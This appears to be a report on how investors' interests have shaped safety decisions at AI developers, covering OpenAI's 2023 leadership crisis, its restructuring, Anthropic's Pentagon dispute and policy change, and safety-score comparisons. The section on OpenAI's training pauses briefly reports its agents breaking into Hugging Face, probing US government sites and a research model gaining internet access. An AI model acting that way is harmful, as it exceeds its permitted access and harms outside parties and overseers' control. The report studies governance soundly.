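A company owes a fixed bill whether or not it releases a model, so the bill alone does not make a two-month safety delay more expensive. But paying it uses up cash, so the company has to ask investors for more money sooner. In the earlier inequality, the bill raises Δp and leaves R unchanged. Anthropic has more than $200 billion available, so it is some way from needing to ask, unless revenue falls sharply.

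### What a listing forces into the open

A company selling shares to the American public has to disclose whatever a reasonable investor would consider important, and investors can sue if it misleads them. Anthropic filed the first public version of its registration statement on 26 October 2026. It filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November, the day before the regulator cleared the sale.

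One revision concerned the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's frontier safety framework, which includes a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress. According to Rijo, Anthropic warned in the November amendment that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and crossing it could trigger extra safety rules. Mowshowitz reads the October filing to mean that self-improving AI is Anthropic's core business plan and that the company will lose to its rivals without it. On that reading, investors are paying for the same ability that the safety policy treats as a danger sign.

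The disclosure may help Anthropic keep its promises. On the filing's first page, Anthropic told buyers that its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit and the interests of people affected by its conduct. It also warned in the filing of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Lichtenberg notes. Shareholders who bought after reading these statements would find it harder to argue in court that a costly safety delay had deceived them.

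Securities law protects investors, and an event can matter greatly to the public without affecting the share price. A company has to report a serious cyberattack on its own systems within four business days of deciding that the attack is important to investors. The rule does not clearly cover the company's model breaking into someone else's system. If the company expected no large fine, lawsuit or loss of customers, it might have no duty under securities law to disclose the incident.

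Legal risk also encourages companies to write vague warnings, which are hard to prove false. This may partly explain why Mowshowitz found that the filing plays down the dangers of AI. A listing produces precise figures for computing contracts, which accountants can check, but much vaguer statements about dangers.

### Influence that leaves no document

A company's filing can give an incomplete account of who has leverage over it. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with its partners' own filings and counted 18 relationships with suppliers, investors and hosts. Both sides named the relationship in only four cases. The prospectus did not mention Akamai, an internet infrastructure company that had disclosed a commitment from Anthropic of about $11.6 billion. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes also differed by $15.7 billion. These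 discrepancies do not prove concealment, because companies have different reporting duties and may value the same asset by different methods.

Private agreements are even harder to trace. Venture investors often sign side letters, which give one investor extra information or consultation rights without changing the main contract. OpenAI has published no prospectus, so outsiders know its investors' terms mainly from announcements, leaks and court papers. Even a listed company can redact parts of the contracts it files if those parts are commercially sensitive and not important to investors.

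Investors can also influence a developer without any contractual right. An embedded engineer from a cloud company may mention that the company's sales team is counting on a spring launch, or the developer's chief executive may remember that the next delivery of chips is under discussion. If the developer then shortened its safety tests, the contracts would not explain the decision, even if all of them were public. The FTC staff had thousands of pages of non-public material, but they asked about competition, and nothing they published shows whether a cloud company ever commented on a safety test.

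## Disputes in which investors' interests met a safety decision

Investors' contracts show only what investors could do. To learn how they acted, we have to look at cases in which a safety decision put their money at risk and someone later described what happened. Five such cases at OpenAI and Anthropic between 2022 and 2026 are reasonably well documented.

The first three are the best documented because Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft brought out hundreds of pages of private messages and many hours of sworn testimony. Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission, and the jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

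### OpenAI dismisses and reinstates its chief executive

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid". By late the following Tuesday he had his job back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

Helen Toner, one of the directors, testified that there was "no one single cause" for Altman's dismissal but a pattern that involved his honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to Fortune (2026). Another director, Tasha McCauley, said the board doubted it could trust what Altman told it, at a time when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. The Mendocino Voice (2026), which covered the trial, also reports her view that OpenAI had been "structured to resist pressure from investors", but that the structure worked only if managers kept the board informed.

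Some of the complaints did concern safety checks. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). If this was the Deployment Safety Board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft, skipping it would also have bypassed the company's largest investor. The directors had also learned of ChatGPT's 2022 launch from Twitter.

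Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI but had no seat on its board. Murati warned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, only 10 to 15 minutes before Altman learned he was being fired. Nadella wanted Altman's team to stay together and wanted a say in how OpenAI was run. *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance* (Jones, 2023) quotes what he said that Monday: "Surprises are bad." Nadella later testified that he had tried to keep Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, from joining Google or Musk or starting a new company. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* quotes him as saying, "We wanted to hang on to the band." In the messages that have come out, nobody at Microsoft asks OpenAI to drop a safety measure.

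Microsoft's most powerful tool was its offer to hire Altman and his colleagues, which Nadella announced on Sunday night. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, already had the papers for a new subsidiary ready by Saturday evening, according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site that read more than 200 documents from the case. Microsoft estimated that taking in OpenAI's staff of about 770 would cost about $25 billion, or roughly $32 million a person, enough to match their pay and the shares they had not yet fully earned.

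More than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's coverage. Microsoft's offer made the threat much more believable, because staff could leave together without losing what OpenAI owed them. But the offer didn't create their loyalty, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had already told Altman and Brockman they would resign.

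Employees also had money at stake. Investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from staff at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. For *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*, Clark, Holmes and Victor spoke to three former employees who had planned to sell and now expected the sale to collapse or fetch a lower price. Once Altman returned, The Information reported that the sale, worth up to $1 billion or possibly more, was back on track. Everyone with shares to sell could see that a prolonged crisis would cost them money, so Thrive did not need to threaten anybody. This fits the argument in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* that staff who own shares can be a greater danger to a safety mission than outside investors. The letter's signatories may also have admired Altman, distrusted the board or wanted to keep their team,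 and nobody has found a way to separate these motives.

The board weakened its own position. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors who voted for the dismissal, testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. Much of the evidence in the memo he wrote for the other directors came second-hand from Murati, and he had not checked it with the people it described. Nadella said he never got a specific explanation beyond the public statement. The board might have kept more support if it had prepared its case and explained it to staff and to Microsoft.

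The crisis also came close to the threat Weiss imagined, in which a board must choose between giving way and letting the company close. According to Sutskever, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman stayed away, and Toner replied that this could be consistent with its mission. Toner was willing to accept that outcome, but Sutskever signed the letter calling for Altman's return to try to save the company. Murati, who had also worked to bring Altman back, said in 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart otherwise.

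Microsoft then helped choose the new directors. On 21 November, Altman texted Nadella, Scott and Smith to ask about possible names. Scott gave Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, a "strong strong no". GeekWire reported that Nadella later acknowledged in testimony that he had objected to Greene and another candidate because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Nadella also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who joined the board the following year. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of his suggestions came from a safety background, Nadella said he hadn't thought safety was the problem.

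Microsoft did not have a full veto over board appointments. Smith called Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, "too risky", but Summers joined the board anyway. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his own suggestions. It was formally free to, but doing so would have been bold when the company's staff had just threatened to move to Microsoft.

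Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness Team, testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024. Campbell had seen the company turn towards products throughout her time there, so it might have dissolved the team under the old board too.

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, blame the directors rather than the investors. They argue that unaccountable people with the power to override investors may do too much as well as too little. In their account, OpenAI's directors nearly wiped out the investors and damaged their own mission, since the most safety-minded researchers eventually left for ventures that could compete with OpenAI. But those researchers left after the board's defeat, and we cannot know who would have left if it had won. The case shows that the formal right to dismiss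 a chief executive gives a board little power if the staff can leave together and a rich investor is ready to employ them.

### The revenue target of 2022

Investor pressure is easier to see in an episode from the previous year. Murati wrote in her 2022 notes that the goal people at OpenAI mentioned most often was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that, according to Nadella and Scott, OpenAI had to reach it to justify Microsoft's next investment of up to $10 billion. OpenAI responded by expanding its sales operation and its business for corporate customers, GeekWire reports.

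Microsoft, an investor without a vote, appears to have changed what OpenAI worked on by making its next payment depend on sales. The evidence is indirect, since Murati was repeating Altman's account of what Microsoft had said. Altman may also have found the target a convenient way to motivate staff. In 2021 he had written to Microsoft that he preferred "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". Nobody testified that OpenAI shortened a safety test to reach the target, so the target's clearest effect was on priorities.

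### Funding that depended on a new structure

At the end of 2024 OpenAI announced that it would replace its "capped-profit" structure, which limited what investors could earn and left the nonprofit in control. Changing a company's legal form can determine who has final authority over later safety decisions, even though it is not a safety decision in itself.

The investors wanted ordinary shares with no limit on their returns, though not all of them saw the old limit as a serious obstacle. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote in 2019 that the cap was larger than the value of 90% of public companies and was not "terribly constraining". But by 2025 OpenAI was worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and new backers were unwilling to invest such large sums on the old terms.

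Investors made their money conditional on OpenAI's restructuring. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion, and press reports said investors could ask for it back if the company did not convert to a for-profit within two years. At the end of March 2025 SoftBank announced a round of up to $40 billion and planned to pass $10 billion of it to other investors. It said the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by 31 December 2025. The amount at risk about equaled OpenAI's revenue for all of 2025.

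| Funding | Amount | Deadline | Consequence of missing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 round | $6.6 billion | Two years | Investors could ask for their money back |
| SoftBank-led round, 2025 | up to $40 billion | 31 December 2025 | Total could fall to $20 billion |

GeekWire describes a stricter condition, under which the financing could not proceed at all without the conversion. On either account, this is the strongest documented example of investors using payment terms to change how a frontier developer is governed. Writing a condition into the deal raises Δp in the earlier inequality to nearly 100 percentage points for the money that depends on it.

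Microsoft's power came instead from its 2019 investment, which had given it approval rights over changes to OpenAI's structure, although an executive testified that it had "zero voting rights". OpenAI therefore needed Microsoft to approve the restructuring to get SoftBank's money, and the two companies bargained hard over the price. Microsoft's bankers valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, while OpenAI's bankers said $353 billion. The companies signed an outline agreement on 11 September 2025 and gave themselves 45 days to complete it. The restructuring closed on 28 October, two days after that period ended and about two months before SoftBank's deadline.

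The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states and had no financial stake in OpenAI, mainly influenced who would control the company. OpenAI had planned to leave the nonprofit as a wealthy shareholder without control of the business. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, it announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge. The final terms in October set binding conditions, including that directors must put the safety mission ahead of shareholders' interests when they decide safety and security questions.

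SoftBank's financing still went ahead. Investors evidently cared more about uncapped shares than about ending the nonprofit's control, or at least did not care enough about control to refuse the deal. The episode also shows why a regulator can be harder to pressure than a board. OpenAI's directors had to consider the risk of not receiving $20 billion, while the attorneys general could insist on their terms because they did not need the money.

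Critics of the deal say the nonprofit still gave up too much. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour, testified that in both 2023 and 2025 the nonprofit gave up significant value without properly assessing what it received in return. OpenAI's lawyer replied that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion and asked which part of its mission it could not afford. Schizer answered that it could have had more. Their exchange did not address whether the nonprofit could still stop a dangerous release.

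OpenAI's managers may have wanted the conversion regardless of what investors demanded. Sutskever testified that without funding there is "no big computer", and compared the difference large funding makes to that between an ant and a cat. If managers already believed this, SoftBank's deadline may have sped up a change they had chosen and given them a useful argument against anyone who wanted to slow it down. The judge disallowed most questions to Nadella and OpenAI's chairman about the attorneys general's role, so the trial added little evidence about how far the final terms differed from what investors and managers would have agreed to on their own.

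### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War concerned limits on deployment that the company had already adopted. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept it, according to the court's chronology in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused two days later. Defence officials argued that the bans were unnecessary because the law already forbade both uses.

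A week after the ultimatum, Reuters spoke to seven people about investors' contacts with Anthropic. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had discussed the matter with Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive. The venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq had also contacted Anthropic's executives and were talking to other investors about possible solutions. Their main aim was to prevent a ban that would stop every Pentagon contractor from using Anthropic's products. Anthropic made most of its money from businesses, and investors expected a stock-market listing.

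Some investors blamed Amodei for antagonising officials. One person called it "an ego and diplomacy problem". But others told Reuters that Amodei could not appear to back down without alienating employees and the customers who had come to Anthropic because of his stance. These investors wanted a calmer argument but did not necessarily want a different policy.

Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, interviewed six Anthropic investors, some of whom are named. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap "did not agree" with Anthropic's position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected it but said that America's adversaries were pursuing the same capabilities with fewer limits. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the dispute to benefit the company, and thought Amodei had done the right thing either way. Smaller investors like these are easier to quote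 than Amazon, but they have less influence on the company.

Amazon's chief executive, Jassy, declined to take Anthropic's side when the company came up at a meeting with Hegseth, according to two people cited in *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026). Amazon sells to the Pentagon too, and Anthropic had reached classified customers through Amazon's cloud. An investor in that position can put pressure on a company by refusing to defend it. A trade group whose members include Amazon and Nvidia wrote a letter expressing concern about the designation, but the letter did not name Anthropic.

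None of these reports describes an investor threatening to withhold money, computing capacity or a vote. Investors talked to Anthropic's executives, to one another and to their contacts in the Trump administration. In that sense, some of them were using their influence to protect Anthropic from the government rather than to change the company's policy.

Anthropic kept the bans, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared its products a supply-chain risk. His department soon ordered their removal within 180 days. Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts under two different laws. It won in California in August, but on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington decided the other case for the Pentagon by two votes to one. The majority held that officials "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse military tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can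 label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar Claude's use in defence work. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

Anthropic was unusually well placed to ignore nervous investors, so its case does not show that developers in general can do so. It had just raised $30 billion, and the Pentagon contract was worth about $200 million, roughly 1% of its annual revenue. Its annualised revenue rose from $14 billion to $19 billion within a few weeks, an increase 25 times the size of the contract. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's store. The founders also controlled the company, and their employees would have been angry if they had given way.

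In the inequality, R was small and Δp may even have been negative, because the refusal attracted customers. A total ban on dealings with Pentagon contractors would have been a harder test, since it could have cut deeply into business sales. The November listing suggests that, by then, public investors did not think the remaining restrictions would cripple the company. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training unilaterally in the same month as the refusal, so we can't treat the refusal as a sign of general firmness.

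### OpenAI halts training

OpenAI paused some training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026, while it was spending enormous sums and needed more money. In theory, we would expect investor pressure to be strongest in this case, but there is less evidence of it here than in any other.

The first pause followed the July cyberattack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) described a pause of "some" training, and Axios described a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. So the pause was probably narrower than Heath's headline implies.

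The second was broader. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported in late September that OpenAI had stopped training its latest models. Hours earlier, the company had disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly while searching federal websites. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI wrote that the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and explained that a research model had gained limited internet access.

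No investor is on record objecting to either pause. The closest thing to a reaction came between the two, after Amodei and Altman called for slower development over the weekend of 12 and 13 September. SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 13% on the Monday (Stanciuc, 2026, *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI*). Other AI-linked shares also fell that day, and those of chip companies fell the most. Shareholders evidently expected a slowdown to cost these companies money, but they were reacting to a proposal for the whole industry, not to OpenAI's own pauses.

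SoftBank had particular reason to worry about OpenAI's value. It was due to have invested almost $65 billion in the company by October, and had raised about $37 billion from loans and bonds during the year. One $10 billion loan used its OpenAI shares as security. If those shares lost value, the lenders might ask for more security or early repayment, depending on the loan's terms. A temporary fall in price can hurt an investor that has borrowed this way, even if the investor believes a pause is good for the company in the long run. But shortly before the call for a slowdown, about 20 banks had committed $11.87 billion to another SoftBank loan for OpenAI, more than the $10 billion it wanted.

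Investors also kept funding OpenAI. Its autumn round valued the company at $1.25 trillion, up from $852 billion in March but below an earlier figure for the same round. We do not know whether the pauses contributed to the lower valuation, since falling AI shares, OpenAI's large bills and the incidents themselves could all explain it.

The pauses had real but modest costs. In the second case, OpenAI stopped training for eleven days, about 3% of a year, and kept selling its existing models. A delayed release loses sales as soon as customers would have paid for the product, while a short training pause only delays a future model. R was therefore much smaller than if OpenAI had withdrawn a popular product.

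Δp may also have been negative. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company and alarmed federal agencies, and lawmakers were calling for restraint. An investor who feared lawsuits or new regulation might have been more worried if OpenAI had carried on as normal. But President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so the company was not simply obeying the federal government. It could have acted out of genuine concern, out of fear of the political consequences, or because its engineers could not trust their test environments, and its announcement would have been the same in each case.

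These pauses refute the strongest version of the argument, that heavy funding makes any costly safety step impossible. They don't show whether OpenAI could pause for six months, or whether it would refuse to restart if its main investors asked it to.

### How these cases came to light

Each of these disputes became public because someone wanted it known or a court forced disclosure. The most informative documents took years to appear.

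| Event | When it happened | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's approval rights over OpenAI's structure | 2019 | Court filings made public in 2026 |
| The $100 million revenue target | 2022 | Murati's testimony and notes, made public in 2026 |
| Microsoft's comments on possible directors | November 2023 | Court filings in 2026, with most names added in May |
| Investors' calls to Anthropic about the Pentagon | February and March 2026 | Unnamed sources, within days |

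The evidence in the first three rows might still be secret if Musk had not sued. The lack of similar evidence about Google DeepMind, Meta or Anthropic is a weak sign that nothing similar happened there, because nobody has questioned their executives under oath about investors and safety tests in nearly as much detail.

The people who supplied the evidence also had a stake in how it looked. Musk's lawyers chose the exhibits that supported his claims, and GeekWire describes them as a partial record. Murati and Sutskever both later founded companies that compete with OpenAI, and Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified. Nadella was defending Microsoft against a claim worth more than $100 billion. Testimony under oath is better evidence than a leak, but the witnesses still had these motives and were recalling events from years earlier.

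In the Pentagon case, most of the important claims about large investors come from unnamed people, who may have spoken to protect a relationship with Anthropic, the government or other funders. Investors' silence is equally hard to interpret. One investor told Albergotti that Anthropic had asked it to say nothing, so counting public supporters would have underestimated how many the company had.

Public disputes are also an unrepresentative sample. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investors and managers disagree about a safety decision 100 times. They settle 90 of these disputes privately, and managers give way in 60 of them. The other ten become public, and managers give way in only two, because a manager who intends to give way has little reason to start a public fight. A reader of the news would conclude that investors win 20% of the time, when the true figure is 62%. The error could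 also run the other way if reporters preferred stories about managers who abandoned their principles.

Fried and Reiter's history of Ben & Jerry's shows that conflicts between a company's owner and its board can stay hidden for years. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to an independent board with power to protect the brand's social mission. For about two decades, the board and Unilever settled their conflicts privately, so anyone looking only at public disputes would have thought the relationship was peaceful. Outsiders saw the arrangement break down only after 2021, when the directors decided to end sales by the company's Israeli licensee.

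Even a complete set of private messages would leave out managers who never proposed a longer test because they expected investors to object. Case histories can show that a certain kind of pressure exists and how it works, as those of the revenue target and SoftBank's deadline do, but not how common it is.

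## Comparing developers with different funders

Case histories show how investor pressure works at individual companies, and comparing developers with different funders may show whether it matters across the industry. Anthropic and OpenAI rely on outside investment, while Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams rely on a parent company's profits. If investor pressure were the main reason developers loosen their safety commitments, the teams without outside investors should loosen theirs less.

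Competition is the main rival explanation. A developer that delays a model while others press ahead may lose customers, staff and influence over the industry. In the earlier inequality, competition raises R, the revenue lost through delay, for every developer. Δp, the damage to the next funding round, matters only to developers that need one. If competition is the main cause, developers with a rich parent company should loosen their commitments about as much as those that need to raise money.

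### How outsiders score safety commitments

The best-known scores appear in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that has long campaigned against catastrophic AI risk. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. A company's overall score is the average of its six area scores. The experts decided for themselves how much each of the 37 indicators counted within an area.

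The score covers much more than promises, including results on safety benchmarks, lawsuits over harm and military contracts. It is also partly circular as a test of investors' influence, because companies get credit on one indicator for a legal structure that puts safety ahead of profit, whether or not that structure has ever shielded them from investors. The institute cannot verify what companies tell it. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, several of the reviewers have significant concerns about advanced AI, and Mistral complains that the method penalises companies that let anyone download and adapt their models.

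In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. The team worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, and did the scoring itself. Scores ran from 8% for the Canadian developer Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best practice found in any of the twelve frameworks on every criterion would score 54%. Frameworks earned credit for including a commitment, regardless of its quality. The ratings also cover only written policies, and a company may not do what its framework promises.

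The two sets of scores are not independent, because the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its safety-frameworks area. Stelling and colleagues rated Anthropic's framework before its most important change, which came in February 2026. Their most useful findings for this comparison are that several companies measure their risk relative to competitors, and that some commitments weakened over time without a clear justification.

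### Seven developers and their funders

The scores below come from the July 2026 index, in which a C is worth 2 points and an A is worth 4. The numerical scores are a better guide than the letter grades because the institute gives OpenAI a C in one place and a C+ in another.

| Developer | Main source of money | Who controls the votes | Score | Main commitment changed since 2024 | Reason the company gave |
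|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cloud and chip companies, venture firms; public shareholders only since its November 2026 listing | Its founders on most matters; a trust elects most directors | 2.66 | Dropped its promise to pause alone (February 2026) | Pausing alone would let less careful rivals set the pace |
| OpenAI | Cloud and chip companies, SoftBank, venture firms | A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation | 2.28 | Allowed itself to relax requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model (April 2025) | Rivals may not use comparable safeguards |
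| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, its parent | Alphabet | 2.01 | Removed the force of earlier promises to pause | Its chief executive has suggested that no company can slow down alone |
| Meta | Its own advertising revenue, and borrowing | Mark Zuckerberg | 1.32 | Weakened its promise to pause, but published a more detailed framework (April 2026) | None recorded |
| xAI | SpaceX since February 2026; outside investors before | Elon Musk, through SpaceX | 0.65 | Gave up its legal status as a benefit corporation (May 2024) | None; it did not announce the change |
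| DeepSeek | High-Flyer, its founder's hedge fund (2025 position) | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng (2025 position) | 0.47 | None to loosen, as it has no published framework | None |
| Mistral | ASML, venture firms, Nvidia, Bpifrance (2025 position) | Its founders and investors | 0.33 | Signed a 2024 pledge to develop a framework, but had published none by June 2026 | It says customers can build in their own safety controls |

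Dependence on investors does not by itself explain why developers weaken their safety commitments. Google DeepMind and Meta do not depend on funding rounds, yet the Future of Life Institute found that both had weakened or voided promises to pause, as had Anthropic and OpenAI. One reviewer observed that all the developers allow themselves to apply their rules less strictly if competitors do not follow similar ones.

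A developer can therefore loosen its commitments without relying on outside funding rounds, though such rounds may still add pressure. Alphabet and Meta also have public shareholders, who may sell their shares if the company falls behind in AI. A developer that loses ground to a rival may also find it harder to raise money, so the funding and competition explanations overlap most at companies like Anthropic and OpenAI.

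DeepSeek is the developer closest to having no outside investors, at least as of 2025, and it has made almost no safety commitments of its own. If it has taken outside money since, it is weaker evidence of how developers behave without outside investors. Either way, Chinese developers work under different regulations and expectations, and Mistral, which has many outside investors, has not published a safety framework either.

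xAI's change of legal status shows how easily outsiders can miss a broken commitment. As a benefit corporation, it had a stated purpose of creating a positive impact on society and the environment. It ended that status in May 2024 but still described itself in court as a benefit corporation a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute. The change became public only in August 2025.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

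Anthropic's change matters most because other companies had modelled their frameworks on its policy. In the 2023 version, Anthropic wrote that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models' abilities outran its safety measures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In later versions, it described the policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

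Anthropic's promise was never absolute. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI policy institute GovAI, explain that a footnote in the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being on course to cause a global catastrophe. The October 2024 version widened this exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer crossed, or was about to cross, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund think that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and did not correct it.

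The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The policy says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." These measures include security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model, which used to be one of Anthropic's own commitments. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons.

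Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors have already contained the risk, it will wait until it matches them. Neither promise covers a close race with at least one careless rival, although Anthropic called that situation likely enough to prepare for.

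The company's main reason was a collective action problem, in which each developer would be safer if all of them slowed down but would lose out by slowing down alone. Anthropic (2026) also said in its announcement that its tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet the strictest security standards without government help. An executive told *TIME* that promising to act alone made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

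None of these reasons involves investors, but a company would be unlikely to name them even if they had been the cause. Anthropic comes closest to admitting commercial pressure in the policy's passage on safety goals, where it says that work on them "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". It now publishes the goals and reports its progress on them, partly to make sure that such work gets enough staff and money, but it does not treat them as binding.

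Some critics concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders now expect the company to make some effort, but not one that would interfere much with its business plans. One Future of Life Institute reviewer thought the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's policy change at first but came to see it more favourably. They explain that under the old policy, crossing a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive to decide that its models had not crossed it. They would rather the company say honestly what it will do than make a promise it would not keep. But they point out that Anthropic could have made inexpensive commitments that competitors could not have exploited, such as a minimum number of staff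 for its safety goals or board approval before it releases its most capable models. Competition does not explain why these were missing, so Anthropic probably also wanted to keep its freedom to act.

The timing gives the investor explanation little support. Anthropic had just raised $30 billion, so it was not short of cash. But it must have written the new policy while negotiating that round, and Google and Amazon promised it billions more in April. A company that raises money this often is always close to a funding round, so almost any date would look suspicious.

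The timing of the new policy fits better with an announcement on 10 February, when Anthropic (2026) said that its latest model had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing the threshold would have required the company to make a detailed case that it had controlled the risk of models pursuing harmful goals of their own. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced that threshold with a higher one and removed the duty to make the case. Anthropic had already published a report on these risks voluntarily, so the old rule was not blocking a release. But the company loosened its commitments just as they were about to become more demanding, which would tempt any developer, whatever its funding.

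Revisions since then have gone in both directions. In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought appropriate. Later that month, it gave its trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers.

### What seven companies can support

Of the developers in the table, Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral depended mainly on outside investors in July 2026. Their average score was 1.76, compared with 1.11 for the four that relied on a parent company, their own revenue or their founder. This difference alone does not show that outside investors make developers safer.

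Chance could easily produce a gap of this size. There are 35 ways to divide seven companies into a group of three and a group of four. If funding had nothing to do with the scores, all 35 would be equally likely, and eight of them (about 23%) would give the group of three at least as large a lead as it has now. Even if the three outside-funded companies had the three highest scores, there would be a 3% chance of that result if funding had no effect.

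The result also depends on how developers are grouped and when they are scored. xAI could just as well belong in the other group, because it had outside investors until SpaceX absorbed it in February 2026 and its framework dates from August 2025. Scores change quickly. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, DeepSeek scored 1.02 and Meta scored 1.10. Seven months later, DeepSeek's score had fallen by 0.55 and Meta's had risen by 0.22.

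| Assumption | Average with outside investors | Average without |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 scores, xAI counted under SpaceX | 1.76 | 1.11 |
| xAI counted as outside-funded | 1.48 | 1.27 |
| The same, with DeepSeek back at 1.02 and Meta up another 0.22 | 1.48 | 1.52 |

The pattern would reverse if one company were moved to another funding group and two scores changed by amounts that the index has already recorded in a single edition. Developers with different types of funding also differ in other ways. The two highest scorers were founded with safety as a stated aim, which may have attracted their staff and some of their investors. "Outside investors" also covers cloud companies, venture firms and state-linked funds, which may want different things.

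Developers with and without funding rounds both weakened their promises to pause, so investors cannot be the only cause. We cannot tell from the scores whether investors add to the pressure of competition, or by how much.

### Records that could separate the explanations

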